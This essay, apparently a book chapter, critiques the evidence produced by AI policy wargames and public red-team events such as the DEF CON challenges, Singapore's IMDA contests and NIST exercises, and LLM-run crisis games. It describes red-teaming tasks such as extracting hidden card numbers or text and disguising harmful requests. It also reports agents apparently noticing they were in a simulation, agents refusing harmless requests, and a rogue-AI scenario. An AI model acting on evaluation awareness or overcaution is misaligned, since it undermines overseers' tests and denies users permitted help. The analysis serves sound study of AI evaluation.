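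The calculation assumes that each group is drawn at random from a larger population, that all groups face the same conditions, that no group affects another, and that the analysts decided beforehand what would count as a yes. Invited groups don't meet these assumptions. RAND began with officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI policy, then added agencies whose work AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by earlier invitees or its own AI experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. People who recommend each other tend to think alike. The intervals therefore show the uncertainty that would remain with perfect sampling, and the real uncertainty is greater.

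Another reason to be careful with "in all exercises" is that a minority view can easily appear in every run, and a reader may take it for a consensus. Smith and colleagues report that in every run at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. Suppose only one person in five would raise a given point. In a room of twelve, the chance that at least one person raises it is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 per cent. The chance that it comes up in all four rooms is then about 75 per cent.

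### 119 people in ten rooms

Later reports in the series draw on more runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten, with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely makes biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the highest-priority capability.

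The "highest-priority" ranking has weaker evidence behind it than the figure of 119 people suggests, because the players in a room hear the same briefing and each other's arguments. If a former deputy secretary opens with a strong case for surveillance, several others may adopt it, and the notes will show broad support that started with one person.

Survey statisticians correct for similarity within groups with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between the views of people in the same group. A ρ of 0 means that players in the same room are no more alike than players in different rooms, and a ρ of 1 means that everyone in a room agrees. Ten rooms with 119 people average 11.9 people each. With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 10.9 × 0.3, or about 4.3. Dividing 119 by 4.3 gives an effective sample of about 28 people.

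Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of the players ranked surveillance first. With 119 independent people, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, so it would be fairly safe to conclude that a majority favoured that ranking. With 28, the margin would be about 18 points, and the true share could be as low as 42 per cent.

The 0.3 is an assumption. At 0.1 the effective sample would be 57, and at 0.6 it would be 16. The formula also treats the rooms as similar in size and as a random sample, which they were not. It requires an answer from each individual, but a discussion often produces only the group's conclusion. In that case there are ten observations, no matter how many people took part.

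Some findings depend less on such counts. RAND had run its Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have already reached it and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

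This result is useful, even though it may sound obvious and some players may have chosen a policy first and the reasons afterwards. It means that counting the recommendations in any run would mostly measure whom RAND invited. It also identifies a disagreement that research outside the game could narrow. Predd and colleagues found that much depended on whether players thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

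### The Baltic wargames and the invasion of Ukraine

None of these AI scenarios has happened, so nobody can compare them with real events. Events did provide a rough test of RAND's best-known military games of the past decade. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, RAND gamed a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, which belong to NATO. Players moved battalions across a map divided into hexagons, and a team of experts decided the outcome of the fighting using tables drawn from combat models.

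*Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* reports that, in games, Russian forces reached the Estonian or Latvian capital, or both, within 36 to 60 hours. Shlapak and Johnson, who wrote the report, called the findings "unambiguous". Further games suggested that about seven brigades, three of them with heavy armour, could prevent such a quick defeat. Running three such brigades and their supporting units would cost about $2.7 billion a year.

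*Preparing for War*, Regnier's critical study of how the games gained influence, counts 24 runs, far more than for any published AI scenario. If all 24 had ended in a quick Russian victory, the exact interval would start at about 86 per cent, but that would be the rate at which Russia wins on that map under those rules. Every run used the same basic estimates of how well Russian units fight and keep themselves supplied. If those estimates were too generous, every run shared the error, and more runs would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. The range of times is also less precise than it looks. By Regnier's account each turn stood for twelve hours, so 36 to 60 hours means three to five turns.

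After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, RAND researchers who had worked on its Russia wargames met to compare the games with the invasion. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* that Russian forces had supply problems almost from the start, which raises doubts about whether they could have sustained a dash to the Baltic capitals. The troops were worse trained and equipped than the researchers had expected. They could not repeat on a large scale what they had done on a small one in Syria and eastern Ukraine, and they did not follow their own planning principles.

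The war in Ukraine was an imperfect test of the games, and the people assessing it had helped to design them. Russia expected Ukraine to collapse and had not prepared for serious resistance, while the games assumed that it would prepare properly for a war with NATO. Russia also outnumbered the defenders by much more in the games than it did in Ukraine. Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that Moscow would repeat its mistake. The war therefore weakens the figure of 60 hours, which depends on how fast Russian units can move and resupply, more than it weakens the case that the Baltic states were exposed. That case rests partly on a simple count, since NATO had no main battle tanks in the field in the baseline scenario.

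Critics had challenged the assumptions years earlier. Kofman (2016), in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East*, asked why Russia would conquer three countries just to show that NATO was weak. He argued that such games can lead their designers to recommend fixes for the game rather than for the real problem. If the map shows too few NATO pieces, for example, the obvious recommendation is to add some. He also thought RAND had made the Russian force too small, but the war exposed a different weakness. Regnier cites a more accurate criticism by Vershinin, who argued in 2021 that the games had overlooked the supply halts Russia's army would need because it depended so heavily on railways.

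*In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) is the designers' reply to Kofman. It points out that the Russian teams chose their own plans, that many different people played, and that the designers combined the games with other kinds of analysis. The designers had also tested the stronger NATO force against a Russian army 60 to 80 per cent larger than the original one, and the NATO force still prevented a quick and easy Russian victory. This test is one of their best pieces of evidence and a good reply to the charge that they had picked a convenient opponent. But they admitted that their public report had left it out, although they had stressed it in briefings to officials.

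Regnier argues that the games gained influence partly because RAND presented them like a scientific experiment, with repeated runs in several places and a transparent method. In her view, the design ensured that NATO would lose. Players could not respond with diplomacy, nuclear threats or action elsewhere, so the only remedy the game could show was more troops. A stronger NATO force did much better in the later runs, so the rules did not guarantee a quick defeat, but this does not address her point about the remedies the game left out.

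RAND's researchers briefed the Pentagon and NATO staff and testified before Congress, and NATO's secretary general sent the report to every member's ambassador. In 2016 NATO decided to station four multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states. Regnier does not claim that the games caused this, and the Baltic governments had been asking for troops long before. She notes that another think tank got similar results from a two-day exercise but had less influence because it offered insights rather than firm recommendations. If she is right about the reason, organisers who want to be heard have an incentive to claim more than their runs support.

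By then the game was also being used to teach. In March 2017 RAND ran it for congressional staff to demonstrate its research, according to the Helsinki Commission (2017), a US government body concerned with European security. A demonstration like this helps people understand a finding but provides no new evidence for it, even though the players may leave feeling that they have tested it themselves.

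### What one run can show

People usually defend small exercises as a way to raise questions and reveal gaps. Smith and colleagues make this case for exercises about AGI, where researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related. Games can help to identify those factors, and the intervals above are mostly irrelevant to that purpose.

The best example in their report comes from a single run. In the second turn, all four groups recommended plans that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Players in one run pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the networks everyone would use to coordinate. A single counterexample is enough to show that a plan is incomplete, and plans that rely on these networks will fail if the networks are down. The problem is more worrying because the other groups apparently didn't raise it.

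Someone still has to check whether a gap that players report is real. Players can report only what they know, and a group of analysts may ask for a secure communications system that the government already has. The officials in charge of emergency communications could quickly tell them so. One run also can't show how important a gap is compared with others, or how much it would cost to close.

*A Tale of Two Wargames* (Compton, 2022) describes what can happen when games only raise the questions. Compton, an analyst in the US defense secretary's office, says the story is fictionalised but happened largely as he tells it. A famous provider spends its budget on one impressive event with the best experts, concludes that the United States needs a much larger force, and briefs Congress. A junior analyst with the same budget and time starts with research. His team finds that the military's plans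 rely on decades-old maps, and about a dozen plays of a small game show that changes in the terrain make the plans unworkable. The team then devises a new plan, plays it about fifteen times and studies each weakness separately, including enemy air defences and supply. The military changes its operational plan as a result.

Compton is arguing for his preferred approach, and one disguised case can't show that it usually works better. But in that case, as he tells it, the studies between games correct assumptions shared by every run, which repeating the game could not do. RAND has also begun to combine methods in its AI work. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) use five tabletop exercises, interviews and a review of earlier research to examine how companies and civil society could reduce the risks of AI.

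Smith and colleagues plan a different kind of follow-up, in which players would receive some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. This could show whether a capability helps players or only appeals to them. If groups that know who attacked them argue just as long and choose the same responses, the government may have better uses for its money. To find out, RAND would have to stop adjusting the scenario between runs and give similar groups the same crisis with and without the capability.

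If one group in four would notice a certain gap, four runs have about a 32 per cent chance of missing it, and ten runs about 6 per cent. Organisers looking for gaps should invite very different people each time and change the scenario whenever the discussion becomes predictable, which can improve those odds.

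## Public red-team events that combine training, publicity and flaw-finding

A dozen people in a simulation can easily overlook a gap, even over several runs. At a public red-team event, hundreds or thousands of people look for failures in a real AI system. In the usual format, a participant at a laptop picks a task from a list and types messages to a model. When she thinks she has made it fail in the required way, she submits the conversation. A judge accepts or rejects it, and points for accepted submissions appear on a scoreboard.

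At a public red-team event, newcomers learn by trying, AI companies meet their critics, and software records every message so engineers can repeat the tests. But even a large collection of failures doesn't show how often a model fails, and the features that help beginners can make that rate harder to work out.

### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON

The best-known event of this kind is the Generative Red Team Challenge, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, organised it with the AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organisers' own slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 164,208 messages,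 slightly fewer than the Business Wire figure.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sponsored the event, and its director spent an hour trying the tasks and talking to students. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. About 2,500 people were in line before the doors opened on the first day.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* describes a contest in which each participant had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks. The tasks included making a model get a sum wrong, invent a landmark, misstate a US law or reveal a credit card number that the organisers had hidden. The top three players each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

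OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main results of the organisers' 2024 transparency report. The most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. The organisers inferred that people with no bad intentions may lead a model into telling them what they want to hear. They also found that the models did not radicalise users who wrote aggressively. The models usually matched the harmfulness of the user's message, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation.

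The organisers called all this a "preliminary exploration" and gave good reasons for caution. The data did not show which developer's model produced each answer. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, so the combined results for all eight don't describe any product that people use. Leaving out the names probably made it easier to get eight competitors to take part, but outsiders can't use the data to choose between them.

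Cohere and Google had models in the contest and employees among the report's authors, who say they worked independently. All the organisers' partners, including the companies, saw the report before publication.

### What the success rates measured

The most quotable results were the success rates. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that participants succeeded in 76 per cent of their submitted attempts to elicit faulty maths, 61 per cent for false geography and 45 per cent for false legal information. These rates cover only submitted attempts to produce errors, but a reader could easily mistake them for how often chatbots get such questions wrong in general.

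But participants submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had made the model fail. Suppose a hundred people each ask a model to add two numbers, and it gives 95 of them the right answer. The other five submit their conversations, and the judges accept four. The success rate is 80 per cent, although the model failed only 5 per cent of the time. The rate mainly measures how often judges agreed with participants that the model had failed.

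The organisers' slides give enough figures to show how much depends on the choice of denominator. The judges accepted 2,702 submissions in total.

| Compared with | Number | Accepted submissions as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything participants submitted | 6,384 | 42% |
| All conversations | 17,469 | 15% |
| All replies from the models, if these were half of the messages | about 82,100 | 3% |

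The slides themselves give the first share as 45.39 per cent, with no explanation for the difference. ITPro Today described the 2,702 as the submissions the organisers had sifted through, but these were only the ones that had passed.

The three shares don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because most users aren't trying to make them fail. The shares also depend on how participants divided their time. The task involving the hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, while one about unequal treatment of minority groups drew 191. The card task had a clear target and participants could easily tell when they had succeeded, while the other required them to get two sets of answers and compare them, so the counts don't show which problem is bigger.

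Points and time limits encourage this kind of choice, much as points made the cadets play more aggressively. With 50 minutes for 21 tasks, players have less than two and a half minutes for each. A player who wants to win will look for failures that are quick to produce and easy for a judge to recognise, so the event will record few problems that develop over a long conversation. The time limit could also make models look safer than they are, because a determined attacker has more than 50 minutes.

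A large crowd is also likely to expose even a rare failure. Suppose a certain message makes a model fail once in 200 tries. If 2,244 people each send it once, about 11 will succeed, and at least one almost certainly will. A headline could then report that 11 people broke the model while its developer replied that it works 99.5 per cent of the time, and both would be right. For an agent that orders insulin, even a 0.5 per cent failure rate may be unacceptable. The hospital needs to know the rate, but a contest that rewards a single success gives nobody a reason to measure it.

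The same design choices make sense for teaching. Students given a set task see what a failure looks like, and they learn from a judge at once whether they have found one. Short sessions let more people take part. The organisers could have collected better data by giving fifty people a week each, but more than two thousand others would then have had no training.

### The 2024 event and its flaw reports

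The AI Village changed the format the following year. *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that single examples of bad behaviour can show testers where to look but are not a proper evaluation of a model. The organisers wanted participants to learn how professionals test models and report problems.

The only target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate filter for harmful messages. Participants had to write a "flaw report" that used data to argue that the system's behavior contradicted its documentation. A panel drawn mainly from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each flaw was significant, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation.

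*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the organisers' account. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund. The paper doesn't say how many reports the panel accepted, but the payments give a rough upper limit. Bounties were $50 or $500, and one participant earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus. If everyone else had received only $50 bounties, about 110 reports would have earned money. The real number was probably much lower, since some of the others would have won $500.

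The main dispute was about what counted as a flaw. In computer security, one working break-in proves that a weakness exists. A language model's answers vary, and one bad answer may be a rare accident, so the panel wanted evidence of systematic failure. It returned most submissions at the first stage of review, usually because they showed a single example of a problem the developers already knew about.

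This frustrated participants, so the panel changed the rules during the first day. It introduced the $50 bounty for interesting single examples and kept $500 for systematic failures. Participants then found they could mass-produce one kind of example, in which a user disguises a harmful request, and at the end of the day the panel stopped paying $50 for those. As in 2023, participants had responded to the scoring. This time the organisers noticed and adjusted it, which helped participants but meant that the panel judged reports from the two days by different standards.

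The panel also had trouble deciding what was harmful. The same answer can be dangerous or useful depending on why someone wants it, and material illegal in one country may be welcome in another. While reading reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the filter to the model in a more permissive way than intended. Some of the flaws therefore came from the event's set-up and might not have appeared in another product built from the same parts.

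The definition of a flaw depended on the organisers, who had deliberately written claims that OLMo could not meet. One participant showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, although a document not provided at the event ruled out that use. The panel accepted the point and changed the documentation to exclude legal advice, which helps people who read it but doesn't change how the model answers. The number of flaws found at such an event depends partly on how much the developer promised, so a developer could lower it by promising less.

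Still, the reports were better evidence than the 2023 submissions. The software logged every prompt and answer, so a participant couldn't submit ten failures and hide ninety successes. Engineers also learn more from a report of systematic failure than from a single bad answer.

The participant who earned $2,350 offers some evidence of learning too. McGregor and colleagues describe him as a security engineer who began by submitting single examples and was annoyed when the panel rejected them. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties and the bonus for the best body of work. He is one of 495 participants, and the organisers chose his story, but by the end he was doing something he apparently couldn't, or didn't, do at the start.

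The change of format made the event less accessible. Participants made about 2.8 submissions each in 2023 but only 0.4 reports each in 2024, so most people at the second event can't have submitted one of their own. Those who did often needed personal help from the panel or from volunteers, who in effect ran a help desk. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the second event as "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. The winner of the prize for best single submission writes in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the goal had moved from one-off failures to major flaws.

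Attendance also fell by more than three-quarters, but the new format may not be the main reason. The first event was a novelty and had White House backing, and the organisers of the second had only three months to prepare. McGregor and colleagues think better instructions, a report template and public examples of successful reports would have reduced the need for personal help, so some of the loss may have been avoidable.

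### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) trained participants before asking them to find flaws in AI models. In November 2024, it and Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries to Singapore to look for cultural stereotypes in four models' answers. Most specialised in language, culture or society and had little experience with AI. They attended workshops to decide which biases mattered most in their countries, then received training, example prompts and time to practise. Another 308 people took part online in December.

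At the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained reviewers agreed in 1,335 cases. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) concludes that it is not difficult to get a biased answer with a single prompt, since 86.1 per cent of the successes took only one. But a success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, one point if it took three, and nothing if it took more. This rule was reasonable because the organisers wanted short examples for an automated test, but it also makes the 86.1 per cent largely a result of the scoring. The successes do support the more modest claim that one prompt can be enough.

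IMDA's figures have the same denominator problem. IMDA states that 55.6 per cent of "all prompts" about race, religion or ethnicity in the English contest produced a successful result, but its table shows that this is 115 of the 207 answers that participants had flagged. IMDA does not give the number of prompts that produced nothing worth flagging.

Reviewers accepted 67.2 per cent of flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2 per cent in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in regional languages, but warns that participants' language skills and other factors may have affected the result. One such factor may be the reviewers, since IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers, each country's own reviewer scored the regional ones, and IMDA acknowledges that people disagreed about what counted as bias. A reviewer in Bangkok may also recognise an insult that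 a reviewer in Singapore would miss, in which case the higher regional rate partly shows that the method worked.

IMDA described its observations as "indicative signals", but the headline of Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* (2025) omitted that caution.

For the second challenge, in January 2026, IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries. After a hands-on training session, they spent three hours trying to extract hidden text from seven simulated AI applications, which were designed in English and then translated into a regional language for each country. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) calculates success rates from all attempts, a clear improvement on counting only those participants flagged. Three of the four broad types of attack worked more often in the regional languages, and the fourth worked more often in English.

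These rates are still a better guide to the contest than to real applications, because the organisers built weaknesses into the applications so that players would have something to find. The easiest applications had no meaningful safeguards. The seven tasks also appeared in both languages, so a player who had solved one in English could try the same idea in Khmer. Unless half of the players started with each language, practice could explain part of the difference between the languages.

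The scoring also limited collaboration. The first person to solve a task earned the most points, and the task's value fell as others solved it. To keep the contest fair, IMDA banned participants from working together. The ban made individual scores meaningful, but it meant that a linguist from Laos and a security specialist from Japan, for example, couldn't work on a problem together, which might have been the most useful introduction of the week. Participants could still talk at the workshops and at a feedback session afterwards. Every participant solved at least one task in each language, which is encouraging for a training event, but without a test beforehand nobody can tell how much of that skill was new.

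### Tests that were meant to teach testers

Government AI safety institutes have also run joint exercises, but these mainly produced knowledge of how to test. They were not public, since the participants were the institutes' own specialists. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes called its first exercise, in November 2024, a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The second covered several languages and was intended to build a better shared method, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

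The network was even clearer about the third exercise. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that test results are "not the primary focus". In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes gave two AI agents the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human reviewers and two other AI models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely.

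Much of what the institutes learned was about the tests themselves. If translators changed a name in a task but not in the software tool that the agent needed, the tool could stop working. Reviewers disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some agents appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. The AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Other testers can use these lessons whatever the pass rates were. The specialists who did the work also took the experience back to their own institutes.

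The report nevertheless includes pass rates. On average, the larger model behaved acceptably on about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one on about 23 per cent. Even if the tasks were a random sample, a result of 46 per cent on 156 of them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and each combination of model and language had only one run. The failures also mix unsafe behaviour with overcaution and incompetence, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, on one type of harmless task, if it couldn't work the tools.

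Seah and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and the two models remain anonymous, which discourages rankings. They still suggest that agents may have greater safety problems than chatbots, because pass rates were low in this exercise but reached about 99 per cent in the previous one. The comparison adds little evidence for this, since the two exercises used different models, tasks and definitions of success. The claim may well be true, though, because an agent can act on a bad instruction.

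### A government exercise without a published report

In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with NIST, the US standards agency, on a red-team exercise that tried to combine open access with expertise. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom were organisers, describe the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifying round. The 457 people who enrolled tested a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film and television guide. The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security.

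This arrangement eases the conflict seen at DEF CON. Beginners can learn in the first round, where weak data does little harm, and participants in the second round have already shown some skill. At CAMLIS, the team looked for vulnerabilities in products from four AI companies or other model owners. It also assessed whether NIST's own guide to generative AI risks was useful to red-teamers.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported in 2025 that around 40 researchers had found 139 new ways to get past safeguards, but that NIST had not published the official results, reportedly for political reasons. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant in what appears to be the same exercise confirms that the team's report never came out. The participant hints at the reason by noting that it was January 2025, the month the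 US administration changed. The timing fits the political explanation but doesn't prove it.

NIST did publish some of the work from that autumn. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (NIST, 2025), a separate report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues on the programme's pilot, covers seven applications from five organisations and includes red teaming. Kennedy and colleagues also describe the CAMLIS exercise and call its results scientifically significant, but their short paper doesn't list the results.

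The participants kept whatever skills and contacts they had gained at CAMLIS, and the companies may have received the findings privately. Outsiders know that there were 139 findings, but without the report they can't tell how many were variations on one idea, how serious they were or how reliably they worked. They also lack the assessment of NIST's guide, which other organisations could have used. A publication agreement signed before the exercise might have secured the release of at least that assessment.

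A more recent competition produced a stronger finding. NIST's analysis of attacks on AI agents reports that attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. This comparison tests whether the same attack works on different models, so the result depends much less on how many people entered or which tasks they enjoyed.

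## AI models as players, referees and note-takers

The AI agents were the subject of those tests, but in a growing number of crisis games, language models do work that people used to do. They play ministers or adversaries, decide what happens next and write up the notes. A game without people can run a thousand times overnight, with no pauses to explain things to beginners. It produces plenty of data, but no people learn from playing or meet each other.

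Hogan and Brennen built a system called Snow Globe for such games. A language model acts as the referee and gives each player a description of the situation and the question, "What action or actions do you take in response?" The players are also language models, each with a short written persona, such as a lawyer or a data scientist. The referee turns their plans into a story of what happens over the next month, and the next turn starts from there. A person can take over any of these roles. When Hogan and Brennen had a single model play the whole group in HAIWIRE, the twenty-minute tabletop on AI incidents, a game finished in under a minute. They see education as the main benefit of having people play, and the range of possible outcomes as a benefit of automation.

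This suggests a way to avoid the conflict between purposes. To produce findings, the health ministry could have models play the hospital incident a thousand times, varying how many hospitals the attacker has reached. It could then invite the pharmacist and the developer's head of security to an afternoon designed entirely for their training, since that session would not need to produce findings. Whether this works depends on what the model runs are evidence of.

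### Fifteen officers against a simulated Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia ran a wargame in which NATO officers faced an AI adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) is unusually clear that the purpose was to find out whether an off-the-shelf AI system could play a hostile state credibly. The institute did not design the game to train the officers or to evaluate NATO's decisions.

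Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries took part, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of five turns, the countries submitted their own priorities and then had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though countries could still act alone.

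The model's prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, with Putin's regime weighted most heavily, and included a penalty for escalation. The model had to produce one national decision per turn. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and began deniable underwater operations. Some officers wanted to keep pressing, while others feared a public defeat over the footage. The officers and four outside specialists on Russia found this mixture of ambiguity and pressure realistic.

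They also found the simulated Russia too logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat or approached another head of state privately, and it raised the pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a 1974 convention. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the convention provides for no such zones. The simulated Russia also offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

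Wolfe traces much of the excessive caution to the prompt, which penalised escalation and did not describe Putin's personal style. The same penalty also favoured the pressure short of war that reviewers praised as realistic, so that result partly reflects an assumption built into the prompt. Wolfe adds that the model did well at forcing the kind of trade-offs a human team would produce, but the game can't show this because no human team played Russia. A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors, but it would still need a prompt that included Russian military intelligence, which this one omitted.

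Wolfe reports no measure of what the officers gained, which is consistent with the game's purpose. They probably got useful practice in arguing with eleven other countries about whether to board a platform, which they may one day have to do, and they could see where their governments' interests diverged. They may also have come away expecting a calmer Russia than the specialists do. In a training event, an instructor could have corrected that impression before the officers left. Here the specialists sent written assessments afterwards, because the institute needed those assessments to judge the model.

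In another game, run in April 2025 by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, the developer of Snow Globe, six players used AI assistants to help them respond to a geopolitical crisis. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters of respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so probably only four players answered. The chat logs were more informative. They show that only one player, the one with the most experience writing prompts, asked the assistant for its sources, which a trainer could teach the others to do.

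### Decision laundering and four other failures

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and "auditable" means outsiders can check it. The worry is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. The hospital incident and other people's experiments can illustrate the five failure modes Matlin names.

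**Decision laundering** matters most for a sponsor. The name suggests that a simulation makes somebody's choice look like a result. For example, an official who already wants to leave the purchasing agent running might have models play the incident a thousand times, then report in her briefing that leaving it on meant fewer shortages in 870 runs. Somebody chose the model, the personas, the wording of the scenario and the referee's instructions, but the minister would see only the number. If patients later died, the ministry could cite the simulation to defend the decision.

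Hogan and Brennen's own test shows how much such choices can matter. Models played the leaders of two invented countries that wanted the same province. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, in 4 when one leader could put national goals ahead of peace, and in 14 when both could. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities, but a sponsor who ignored the warning could get a peaceful or a warlike finding by changing a sentence or two in the instructions.

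Sponsors could always bias a game, but models make it easier. The official can try ten versions in a morning and report only the one she likes. Running that many with human players would be far too expensive. She also faces less opposition, because a model playing the attacker will not protest about its instructions the way Van Riper did. Publishing every version she ran, with the prompts, would show readers which results she left out.

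Laundering can also happen when people play and a model takes the notes, since the model's summary can inflate a passing remark, as a human analyst's can. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, still see transcript analysis as a good use of models, for example to find moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions. They want human analysts to interpret what the model flags. However, transcript analysis needs a full transcript, which may make officials less frank. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a practitioner's account, gives people the job of keeping awkward moments in the record and separating insights from artefacts of the game.

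**Adjudication opacity** means that nobody can see why the referee ruled as it did. Snow Globe's referee receives the players' plans and an instruction to weave them into a cohesive narrative. A common reason for its poor rulings is that it invents plans the players never made. The same month as the George Mason game, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tested models as referees, players and assistants. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the game without people had a coherent story but "critical procedural failures". A good story can therefore hide broken rules. In a first game with people, the AI taught well but was weak at applying the rules accurately. Structured rule formats then improved its rulings, though the centre gives no figures.

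**Role collapse** happens when a model drifts out of its assigned role. The simulated Russia that behaved like an orderly bureaucracy may be a mild case. Brennan and colleagues found that a small model often favoured diplomacy even when its persona called for something else, and that a larger model did so less. If one model plays all forty hospital managers, they may all hesitate at the same moment, and a reader could mistake this for agreement among forty people.

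**Escalation through adjudication** occurs when the referee makes a crisis worse although no player chose to escalate. Hogan and Brennen told their referee to include unexpected consequences, because riots and terrorist attacks happen without a leader's order. This makes the story more realistic, but a war may then start in the referee's narrative. The one conflict between two leaders with orders to avoid war could have begun that way.

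**Failure of strategic imagination** is a particular problem for a sponsor who wants new ideas. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames in which an AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history this way would be little help in a crisis without precedent.

### The case for using the results anyway

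League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argue that AI play should be compared with human play, which is also flawed. RAND's Baltic games and Intelligence Rising had serious weaknesses, and governments have never demanded a safety case for human games. When models play, a researcher can specify each player's background and record every prompt and answer. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* adds that human games are costly and opaque, and that wider access to AI tools would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy.

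This reply is strong where someone can check the result. If a model playing the attacker generates the claim that the hospitals' telephone orders pass through the same compromised system, an engineer can verify that, whatever its source. Defense One (2025) likewise published an argument that AI is safer to use on familiar topics, where people can cross-check its work, than on poorly understood ones. The reply is much weaker for a claim such as "ministers will hesitate to suspend the agent". The flaws of human games are a good reason to distrust that claim when it comes from people, but they don't make it more reliable when it comes from a model.

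Matlin does accept using open-ended wargames today to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions, but for no other purpose. Suppose the ministry plans to let an AI adviser recommend when to suspend purchasing agents. A wargame can confront the adviser with conflicting reports and an impatient minister. If the adviser then gives dangerous advice, the ministry has found a fault in the system it was about to use. Such an exercise is close to a red-team event. Good advice under pressure proves less, and Matlin stresses that a stress test is not itself a safety case.

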